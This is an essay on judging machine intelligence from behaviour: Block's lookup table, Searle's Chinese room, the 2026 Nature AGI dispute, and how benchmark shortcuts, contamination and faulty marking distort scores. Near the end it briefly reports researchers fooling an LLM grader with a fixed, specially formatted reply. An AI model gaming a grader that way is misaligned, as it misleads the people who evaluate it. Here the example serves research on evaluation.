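Block has to defend the claim that the machine is unintelligent, because someone who likes the behavioural definition will resist it. He argues that the replies display the programmers' intelligence. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Anyone who saw only the games would think him brilliant until they learned his method. So we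 already accept that a performance can mislead us when it comes from someone else's intelligence.

If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block would credit the machine rather than the engineers with what it worked out, just as our intelligence is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it.

He also doesn't think an intelligent being has to think as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. Refusing to call them intelligent, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". Psychologism rules out some kinds of process but doesn't require any particular one.

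Block says the list-searching machine lacks "richness" of information processing. He admits that he can't say much about what this richness is, but he thinks he doesn't have to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a theory of life. That is good enough for a refutation, but it gives us nothing to apply to much harder cases, such as language models.

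### The size of the table

Block needs his machine to be possible only in principle. It is easy to calculate how far it is from being possible in practice. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a conversation 500 tokens long, which is fewer than 400 words of English. With 50,000 choices at each position, the number of different strings is

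50,000^500 ≈ 10^2349

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Almost all of these strings are gibberish, but a table that left them out would still be enormous. Suppose that the interrogator writes half of the tokens, that the table holds one reply to each message, and that only three tokens are plausible at each of the interrogator's 250 positions. The table would have to cover 3^250, or about 10^119, different conversations. Real interrogators have far more than three options, and they may type gibberish on purpose to see what happens.

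Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks a small addition to the definition solves the problem: a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, meaning that each additional word multiplies the storage needed. Block had considered an amendment of this kind and counted it as a concession to his view, because it concerns the inside of the machine, which a conversation can't test. Shieber replies that a conversation can test for it, given some very weak assumptions about physics. No machine could hold a table big enough for a long test, so any machine that passes one must work in some other way.

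He also has to get from a finite number of good replies to a general capacity. A monkey at a typewriter might, after all, produce an hour of excellent conversation by luck. Here Shieber borrows an idea from theoretical computer science, the interactive proof, in which a verifier puts random questions to a prover and accepts a small, calculable risk of error. Suppose that a system can deal with at most half of all possible questions. The chance that it nevertheless gets more than three quarters of k randomly chosen questions right is less than

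e^(−k/16)

For 100 questions this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 questions about 1 in 10^27.

Shieber offers this as an analogy, not a formal proof about conversation. It is weakest in assuming that questions are chosen at random. Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. Even in a long test, an interrogator who asks a thousand questions about people's weekends learns very little about how a machine would answer other kinds of questions.

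Shieber later calculated the longest test that a memorising machine could support, given the radius of its storage and the density of information in space and time (*Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, 2014). At a given density, a store's capacity grows with the cube of its radius, but the table the machine needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so the table soon outgrows any store. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

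### Small mechanisms

Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument and leaves open whether another argument against the Turing test succeeds. His reply shows that a language model can't be Block's machine. GPT-3's 175 billion weights could not store separate replies to 10^119 conversations, so it must compute most of its replies from something far smaller than a list of them.

Many mechanisms are smaller than the list, though, and some, like ELIZA, are tiny. A program might work from general principles or combine thousands of narrow rules of thumb that happen to cover what people usually ask. Both kinds of program would fit on an ordinary computer, so the size argument doesn't help us tell them apart.

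Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, puts this more provocatively in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. But he is right that ruling out the lookup table doesn't settle how small an unintelligent system with good behaviour could be.

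In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing gave an example of how little replies can reveal about the program that produces them. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. Trying all of the roughly 10^16 numbers, at two seconds each, would take about 600 million years.

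He was answering people who thought that if fixed laws governed human behaviour, we would have noticed them. The example also gives reason to doubt that a mechanism can be inferred from outputs alone. Most behaviour is easier to interpret, since Turing presumably picked a program that scrambled its input. A pupil who writes 370 for 25 times 16, for example, reveals a good deal about her method. Still, if observers can't use a 1,000-unit program's replies to work out how it works, they should be careful about claiming to have done so for a language model with hundreds of billions of weights.

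### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room (1980), often mentioned together with Block's machine, is a separate argument about meaning. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he sends back answers that a Chinese speaker would find perfectly good, without understanding a word of them. Searle concludes that running a program, which only manipulates symbols, is not enough for understanding.

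The best-known response to Searle, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a person understands Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then be the entire system and would still not understand. Defenders of the systems reply don't accept this, because the process he carries out might still amount to understanding even if he himself doesn't understand Chinese.

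Block objects to a particular, trivial program, so his objection might not apply to a better one. Searle's objection applies to every program, even one that copied human reasoning step by step, so no discovery about how a language model works could answer it. Shieber dismisses it as an article of faith. Whether or not that is fair, we can't use the argument to decide which of two programs is more likely to understand, because it applies equally to both.

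### Intelligence as the best explanation

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in early 2026, argues that current language models already have general intelligence. Four researchers at the University of California San Diego wrote it: Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher; Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist; Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist (not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing test experiment); and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

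Chen and his colleagues define intelligence in terms of breadth and depth. In the University of California's account of their article, Erika Johnson explains breadth as ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance within those domains. Chen and his colleagues don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either. They also don't require a machine to think the way people do.

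They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, and GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in the Turing test belongs there. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people make. They think that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

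Chen and his colleagues' central argument, quoted in Daily Nous, is that we infer other people's understanding from their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. No single test is definitive, but the evidence accumulates. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains what we observe. If a stranger can discuss a novel, find the bug in a program and solve an unfamiliar geometry problem, the natural explanation is that the stranger is intelligent. Chen and his colleagues see no good reason to treat a machine differently.

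They suspect that many of the extra conditions critics impose come from anthropocentric bias, the habit of taking human peculiarities for requirements. They answer the objection that a model has no body by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They answer the objection that it doesn't set its own goals by arguing that an oracle which spoke only when asked could still be intelligent. These replies have some force, but Daniel Story, another participant at Daily Nous, noticed a tension between them and the commentary's starting idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, it is hard to dismiss them as a human peculiarity.

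Maudlin objects to the comparison with people. He agrees that we infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but he thinks the inference should use all the available evidence, and with people we have a lot of evidence besides their behaviour. A glance at an apple in a grocery is enough to tell us that it grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf.

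Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that a person's nervous system, childhood and evolutionary history all support their report of pain, and that we have no such evidence when a machine types the same words. Millière and Buckner make the same point about theory of mind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of an adult human being able to reason and 100 to 1 against a machine being able to. Both get a high mark on a test, and a high mark is 50 times as likely from a system that reasons as from one that doesn't. By the odds formula, the odds become 50,000 to 1 in favour for the person but are still 2 to 1 against for the machine. So Maudlin can interpret the same score differently for the person and the machine without being prejudiced. But a second high mark on a test of the same strength would bring the machine to 25 to 1 in favour, and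 a third to 1,250 to 1. Chen and his colleagues can therefore accept Maudlin's point about the starting odds and reply that there have been a great many tests.

This reply works only if the tests are independent, meaning that a system that passed one without reasoning would be no more likely to pass the next. Block's machine is the extreme opposite, because it is designed to produce whatever an intelligent system might have said. The ratio is therefore 1 for every test, and even a million conversations would be no evidence against it. We can exclude it only because it is physically impossible. For language models, the question is whether some compact mechanism that nobody would call intelligent can pass one test after another.

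Another participant asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, would persuade him that a machine working very differently from us was intelligent. He said that output alone would not, citing the look-up table. That seems too strong. The table shows that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence, but any inference to the best explanation could turn out to be wrong. Since the table can't exist, it is not a competing explanation for what an actual machine has done.

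### Does next-word training explain the answers?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) thinks that the statistical optimisation of token prediction is enough to explain what language models do, without any appeal to understanding. Engineers designed and built these models, and their operating principle is known. We don't fully know how human minds work, so when people behave intelligently we have no alternative to calling them intelligent. Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

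The argument is older than language models. Shieber recounts an exchange from the 1970s in which James Moor defended the Turing test as good evidence of thinking. Douglas Stalker replied that a machine's success was better explained by its following a particular computational procedure. Moor answered that intelligence was at least as good an explanation.

Training explains some of what models say. A system trained on human writing will tend to produce the kinds of sentences humans write, including ones about feelings and childhood memories, whether or not anything in the system corresponds to them. This is a good reason not to take a model's reports about itself at face value.

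The fact that developers train models to predict tokens explains much less about what models can do. Developers train both weak and strong models this way, so if that fact were enough to explain why a strong model solves an olympiad problem, we would expect the weak model to solve it too. A real explanation has to include something that the strong model has and the weak one lacks, presumably the procedure the strong model acquired in training. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without a detailed account of how their abilities emerged. Vannacci's explanation is a clear case of what Millière and Buckner call the Re-description Fallacy.

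Similarly, we know the process that produced human brains, in the sense that natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants. This doesn't tell us how Anna multiplies 25 by 16, or show that she isn't really multiplying.

Vannacci's condition for accepting machine intelligence is also one that no computer could meet, because the arithmetic in its processors fully accounts for everything it does, however clever the result. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour just as completely, people would fail the condition as well. Vannacci's answer is that we formed the concept of intelligence from human beings, so an explanation of how they think could hardly show that they don't. Block similarly asks what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. If "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to admit that the machine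 was intelligent too. But on this view, whether a system is intelligent depends on whether its mechanism resembles ours in the right respects, not on whether we know the mechanism. Knowing that a language model predicts tokens doesn't settle whether it resembles us in those respects.

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to use the same signs both to build a system and to evaluate it. Philosophers once treated fluent language as a sign of thought, and engineers have since trained systems to produce such language. When a model passes the bar exam, he thinks we should say only that it behaves as if it knew the law.

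This is close to Goodhart's law and is a good reason to give little weight to fluency. The argument is weaker for tasks where looking right isn't enough. Salvaggio himself observes that code either runs or doesn't, and that it is hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that codes.

In Shieber's comparison, critics of the Turing test think of intelligence as something like a bad cold, while defenders think of it as something like fluency in Italian. A boy who wants to stay home from school can fake a cold by coughing, because a real cold also involves a germ. But it would be silly to say that a man who had chatted for an hour in perfect Italian was only faking his fluency. Programming looks much more like fluency in Italian. Comforting a lonely person, another of Salvaggio's examples, may be more like the cold, since the person wants someone who is actually there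 and cares.

### Does a different process mean no intelligence?

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is the longer version of a reply that Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published in *Nature*. Quattrociocchi is a data scientist, Capraro studies human behaviour, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of claims about language models.

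Part of their reply is that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that Chen and his colleagues have weakened it to mean good results on familiar tasks. As evidence that models fall short of the original standard, they cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But productivity is a poor measure of intelligence, because how quickly firms change depends on much besides the ability of their tools. The reply also includes claims that models lack persistent goals and struggle with long tasks. These claims are about the models of early 2026 and need to be checked again for newer ones.

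More generally, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that similar behaviour can come from fundamentally different processes. In 1964, Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi et al. point out that this doesn't show abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond what the pigeons had learned to do.

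In a modern example, a study asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final classifications often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, citing the uncertainty. The models tended to give confident verdicts in the same cases, even when the input explicitly said the evidence was uncertain.

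In both examples, success on a narrow task hides a difference. But the researchers in the news study found that difference by looking at more behaviour: the confidence and reasons given with each verdict. A test that scored confidence as well as classification would have detected the difference. The study is therefore much better evidence against narrow tests than against behavioural evidence in general. Marcus and his co-authors go too far when they write that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support intelligence.

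They also need to explain why working differently from us would mean lacking intelligence. Block's Martians and his list-searching machine both work differently from us, but only the Martians are intelligent. The machine isn't, because it can't say anything its programmers had not already thought of. Anyone making a similar case against language models has to say what they lack. The ability to respond to uncertainty is a reasonable candidate, because judging evidence well includes recognising when it is weak. But people are often overconfident too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no intelligence.

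Some participants in Leiter Reports' discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* suggest another candidate. They say models only interpolate, filling in the gaps between examples they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. One of them adds that most of what humans do, including in science, is also interpolation, so the limitation would matter only in unusual circumstances. Another participant, who has written with Millière, doubts the distinction is still useful. A model's inputs vary along so many dimensions that almost any new one lies outside the range of the examples, and nobody can say exactly what range a training set drawn from much of the internet covers. This participant would rather ask which algorithms researchers can identify inside the models.

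### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, use the term "strange intelligence" for a mind that is capable but unlike ours. Such a mind can combine superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that hardly any human would make. They call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test checks for outward familiarity in conversation.

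One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, so that a system is more generally intelligent the wider its range of goals and environments. There are very many kinds of goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them against one another, so any single scale from stupid to brilliant, with the human level marked on it, is arbitrary.

One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is programs that label images. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that people don't notice but that make a program label it wrongly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Critics have taken the labelling errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions,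 and we don't take these as proof that people lack intelligence.

The idea that AI is a strange intelligence counts against both sides of the *Nature* dispute. If it is right, one absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and, as Mitchell also warns, a high score on one kind of test doesn't show that the system has the other abilities that would usually accompany such a score in a person. This second point weakens the argument made by Chen and his colleagues but doesn't defeat it, because they cite evidence from several domains.

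Block's machine is a problem for Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. It uses stored information to achieve a wide range of conversational goals, so the definition would seem to count it as intelligent. They could reply that looking things up is not using information in the relevant sense, but then they would have to explain what that sense is, which is the same difficulty Block had with "richness".

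A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), takes a similar view of the *Nature* commentary. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. Some of the dispute is about words, since Chen and Marcus could agree on every test result so far and still disagree about whether to call AI generally intelligent. But they would probably also disagree about how well a model will do on an unfamiliar task, and choosing a definition won't settle that.

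### The comparison with behaviourism

Konigsberg thinks that relying on outputs has held AI research back, much as behaviourism once held back psychology. From John Watson's manifesto of 1913 to the late 1950s, academic psychologists accepted only observable behaviour as scientific evidence. They distrusted the earlier method of having trained observers report on their own experience because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, laboratories couldn't reliably reproduce one another's results. Restricting themselves to behaviour made psychologists more rigorous, but it also stopped them from asking about reasoning and the other inner processes they most needed to explain. The cognitive revolution of the late 1950s made such questions respectable again.

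Like Millière, Konigsberg traces AI's habit of judging intelligence by behaviour to Turing, from whom benchmark builders inherited it. Konigsberg wants to keep using behavioural evidence but stop treating it as sufficient for claims that a system reasons or understands.

That criticism is fair, but the history also suggests that behaviour can reveal a lot. Cognitive psychologists mostly couldn't look inside people's heads either, so they timed responses, studied errors, and designed tasks on which two possible processes would lead to different answers. Edward Tolman had already run a test of this last kind on rats while behaviourism was still dominant. He trained rats to take a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and gave them a choice of new paths. The path they chose most often led towards the food. Rats that had only learned a sequence of turns would have had no reason to prefer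 that path, so the result is evidence that the rats had learned something about where the food was.

Konigsberg also claims that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that has memorised a table of the same answers. This is true if the two give identical answers to every possible question. But no real table covers every question, so a system that relies on memory will eventually be asked one it has no stored answer to, and an examiner can look for such questions.

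## How right answers arise from shortcuts and memorised material

No machine can store a reply to every possible conversation, but a benchmark contains only a limited number of questions. A model may answer many of them correctly by using a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Its training data may also have included the questions or their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. An examiner who looks only at the score may then credit the model with an ability it did not use.

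### Two solvers with the same score

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. Solver A knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, so she can expect to score 40 + 30 = 70. Solver B knows nothing about the subject but always picks the longer answer. On this test the longer answer happens to be right 70 times, so B also scores 70.

To tell them apart, the examiner can write a new test on the same subject in which the longer answer is right only half of the time. A should score about 70 again, and B should fall to about 50. Now suppose that one of them takes the new test and scores 70. If we treat the questions as independent, A has a 0.7 chance of getting each one right and B has a 0.5 chance. The score then favours A by a ratio of

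(0.7 / 0.5)^70 × (0.3 / 0.5)^30 ≈ 3,700 to 1

The same score on the original test favoured neither of them. Real test questions often come in related groups, which would make the ratio smaller but usually still large.

A balanced test also gives a rough estimate of how much a solver knows. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest can expect a score of s = k + (1 − k)/2, so

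k = 2s − 1

A score of 70% corresponds to knowing 40% of the answers, 60% to knowing 20%, and 50% to knowing none. Many real solvers presumably combine A and B, using some knowledge and some tricks. The drop in their scores indicates how much they relied on the trick, as long as the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

### Word overlap in sentence inference

The examiner in this example knew which cue to balance, but in practice researchers have to guess which rule a program might be using and then write questions on which that rule fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, so that the second must be true if the first is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by interpreting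 the passive, or by assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. That assumption would also lead it to accept "The judge paid the actor", which the original sentence does not entail.

MNLI, a popular benchmark for this task, has about 393,000 training examples. McCoy and his colleagues found 2,158 that fit the crude rule and only 261 that contradict it, so a program that followed the rule on these examples would be right 89% of the time. They suspected that programs trained on MNLI had learned this rule or one of two narrower versions of it. To test this, they generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, half of which the rules get right, and tried them on four programs. The best known, Google's 2018 language model BERT, had scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions.

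| Rule: a sentence entails... | Example where the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

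BERT averaged about 55% over the whole balanced set, not much better than solver B. The low figures in the last column are more informative than 50% would have been, because random guessing would get half the answers right. A program that gets 96% wrong must be following some faulty rule.

The sentences were also hard for people. Online workers got 76% right overall, but they did about equally well whether the rules gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's lopsided results.

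McCoy and his colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples of the same kinds, which increased its training data by about 8%. Its accuracy rose to nearly 100% in all six categories. Other researchers had already found signs that BERT could tell subjects from objects. It therefore probably had much of the information it needed (competence), but training on MNLI had done little to make it use that information (performance).

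The retraining only partly solved the problem. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra examples, BERT handled some of them but failed completely on others. It seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. For instance, it rejected every valid inference from a passive sentence, probably because all the passives in its extra training were examples of invalid inferences.

### Arguments without the argument

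Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were suspicious of a test result that looked too good. Each question on the test gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that connect the reason to the claim. The program has to pick the warrant that makes the argument work. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

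BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao doubted that it had enough information about monopolies and search engines to reach this score without shortcuts. They found that certain words in the warrants helped predict the right answer. In 64% of the questions, only one warrant contained the word "not", and that warrant was right 61% of the time. Other common words and phrases were similarly predictive. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without any claim or reason, its best run still scored 71%.

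To balance these cues, they added a mirror image of every question. The claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the reason stays the same, and the right warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. Any feature of the warrants alone now points to the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in the other. BERT averaged 50% on the mirrored test, and its best run scored 53%.

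Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". This seems right about how BERT scored 77%. By the formula above, even its best score on the mirrored test is what we would expect from a solver who knew 6% of the answers. The mirrored test is weaker evidence about what BERT could have learned, because Niven and Kao trained it on the original questions, where following the cues raised its score.

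BERT is much smaller than current models, and developers no longer rely on training a separate model for each small task, so current models may well have none of these particular shortcuts. But BERT did well on questions it had never seen, and the scores alone did not show how. That became clear only when someone tested for a specific cue.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 to replace the Turing test with one designed to rule out shortcuts. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern object that the Turing test requires deception and that a program can avoid answering questions by joking or changing the subject. They wanted short questions with definite answers.

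In their best-known example, a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it's too big", and the contestant has to say which of the two is too big. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included one in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. The examiner gives the contestant one sentence from each pair, chosen at random.

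Under this design, a program that ignores the word that changes, for example by always picking the nearest noun, will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it scores 50% on average. The designers also tried to exclude pairs in which the changed word reveals the answer. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They thought that without such shortcuts, a program would have to work out that things fail to fit when the contents are too big or the container is too small. They called the test "Google-proof", provided that nobody had posted the answers online.

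For several years programs did badly on Winograd schemas. NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that the best of six entrants in the only contest, in 2016, scored 58%, and that the organisers awarded no prize and held no second round. That score is about 35 right answers out of 60, and the best of six people guessing at random would do as well roughly half the time. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) notes that the first system to beat chance on the original collection reached 57.1% in 2018.

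Language models then solved the problem within about a year. A model can tackle a schema by replacing the pronoun with "the trophy" and then "the suitcase" and comparing how probable the two sentences are. Developers improved on this method by fine-tuning models, which means training them further, on similar sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) records accuracies of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with around 95% for people.

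Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the test's original designers, helped write this post-mortem. It concludes that the test was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but did not adequately test common sense. Part of the evidence is that some schemas contained cues after all. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People write about repairing roofs far more often than trees, so a program can answer from word association. Other researchers found 37 such sentences in a standard set of 273.

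This isn't nearly enough to explain the scores, because a program that solved those 37 by association and guessed the rest would get only 57%. Yanai Elazar and colleagues looked for subtler cues by turning the schemas into nonsense that no person could be expected to answer. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time. RoBERTa had scored over 80% on the real sentences in some tests, so the cues that survived in the nonsense may account for about a third of its advantage over guessing. Elazar and colleagues attributed the rest of the apparent progress to lenient scoring and to knowledge that had leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these problems as well, the models' performance dropped considerably.

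Kocijan and colleagues also argue that the ability might be confined to pronouns. People use the fact that big things don't fit into small containers to pack a van, follow a film or program a robot. A fine-tuned model might use it only to resolve pronouns. This is a reasonable worry about models trained specifically for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis covered only such models. They also cite nonsensical answers that language models gave at the time, but those examples are several years old. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found that language models do well on standard tests of what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, but often fail when he slightly changes the conditions in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. Even the newer models he tested, such as Llama 3.1, are well behind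 today's best.

Some people had predicted the outcome. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that clever engineers would find brute-force tricks for this narrow kind of question without making any progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that scored 72.5%.

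The designers had good reasons to think that no shortcut they knew about was likely to produce a high score. They inferred that a machine was unlikely to score highly without common sense. This inference depended on the assumption that if people use common sense to do a task, a machine must do so too, which the designers now regard as a mistake.

### How test questions get into training data

Davis had put the Winograd schemas on the web, and authors of articles about AI have repeated the trophy sentence hundreds of times. Developers train language models on text from much of the web, so a model trained after 2011 may well have read the sentence together with its answer. "Google-proof" therefore had a time limit. (Davis also wrote 60 schemas that he has never published.)

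Contamination can happen without cheating. According to Ananya, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP. Benchmarks can also share questions. Kocijan and his colleagues point out that the training questions in one later benchmark largely overlap with the original Winograd collection, so a model trained on those questions and tested on the Winograd collection will get an inflated score.

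Developers can look for contamination by searching their training data for the text of the test. Outsiders usually can't, because most companies don't release the data. A search for exact wording will also miss a paraphrase, a translation or a forum post that discusses the solution. Another method is to see whether the model can reproduce the test. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes a study which found that GPT-4 had learned five of seven public data sets well enough to generate accurate samples from them. Reproducing a test is strong evidence that the model was exposed to it, but failing to do so isn't much evidence that it wasn't, since a model might recognise a question and recall its answer without being able to recite the question.

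A third method is to compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones. Fodor cites a test on which GPT-4 got 65% of published physics questions right but only 26% of questions newly generated by the examiners. He also cites an estimate that models in the GPT-3 family scored about 20 percentage points higher on benchmarks they could have seen than on newer ones. These gaps are large, but part of each may come from differences in difficulty, and the models are old.

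How much contamination inflates a score depends on the model's ability as well as on the number of leaked questions. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions and would get a share p of all questions right without help. If the leaked questions are typical of the test, then

expected score = m + (1 − m)p

and the inflation is m(1 − p). With 30% of the questions leaked, a model that would have scored 20% gets 44%, a gain of 24 points. A model that would have scored 70% gets 79%, a gain of only 9 points. A strong model therefore gains less from the same leak, because it would have solved most of the leaked questions anyway. The leak also narrows the gap between the two models from 50 points to 35, so it distorts comparisons between them.

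Exposure to benchmark material can raise a model's scores even when it has not memorised any answers. Fodor cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned models on the practice portions of several benchmarks. The models' scores doubled, but training on some of the benchmarks made them worse at other tests. They had presumably learned the typical form of the questions and answers, as a student does by working through past papers.

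A right answer can also come from memory rather than a procedure, as it did for Carl, who knew that 25 times 16 is 400 but couldn't multiply. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues trained GPT-3 on most multiplication problems up to four digits by two, and gave it worked steps for many of them. Ananya reports that the model was nearly perfect on problems it had seen but did poorly on ones it hadn't. The researchers also examined the steps written out by the models they tested, and found cases where the steps were completely wrong but the final answer was right.

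### When the marking is wrong

Scores can also be too low, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a bug report, and edits the code to fix the bug. It gets credit only if the edited code passes a set of automated tests. The projects are public, so the original programmers' fixes are usually online too.

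On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of this benchmark, which The Decoder covers in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* in September 2026.

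A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore still lose marks on up to 82 of them, about 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI examined, which were ones that models often failed. One would expect to find overly strict tests among those problems. To find tests that are too lenient, OpenAI would have had to examine problems that models usually pass.

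Contamination and faulty marking may not cancel out. Suppose a test accepts only code that gives a function a particular name, but the bug report never mentions that name. A skilled programmer who hasn't seen the original fix will probably fail, while a model that remembers it can pass. A pass on such a problem is better evidence of memory than of skill. As models approach the maximum score, such problems may account for more of the remaining differences between them.

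### Fodor's case against benchmarks

Fodor uses evidence like this to argue that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to the general cognitive abilities of language models. He thinks a benchmark score matters only if it predicts how well a model will do on similar but not identical tasks, and he sees little reason to expect that it does. Benchmark questions leak into training data, developers choose their designs and training methods to raise the scores, and few benchmark designers have checked whether a high score predicts success at real work. Models can also do much worse when researchers add irrelevant information to mathematics problems.

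Several examples show that a model can score well without the expected ability. In one study, researchers used language models to grade other models' answers. They built a "model" that gave the same fixed reply to every instruction, formatted to confuse the grader. This worked even on GPT-4 about 80% of the time.

Researchers showed that language models could predict the results of neuroscience experiments from abstracts better than human experts. A later team trained models on neuroscience articles with the letters in reverse order, and these models did slightly better than ones trained on normal text. This makes it unlikely that the models were reading the abstracts as a neuroscientist would.

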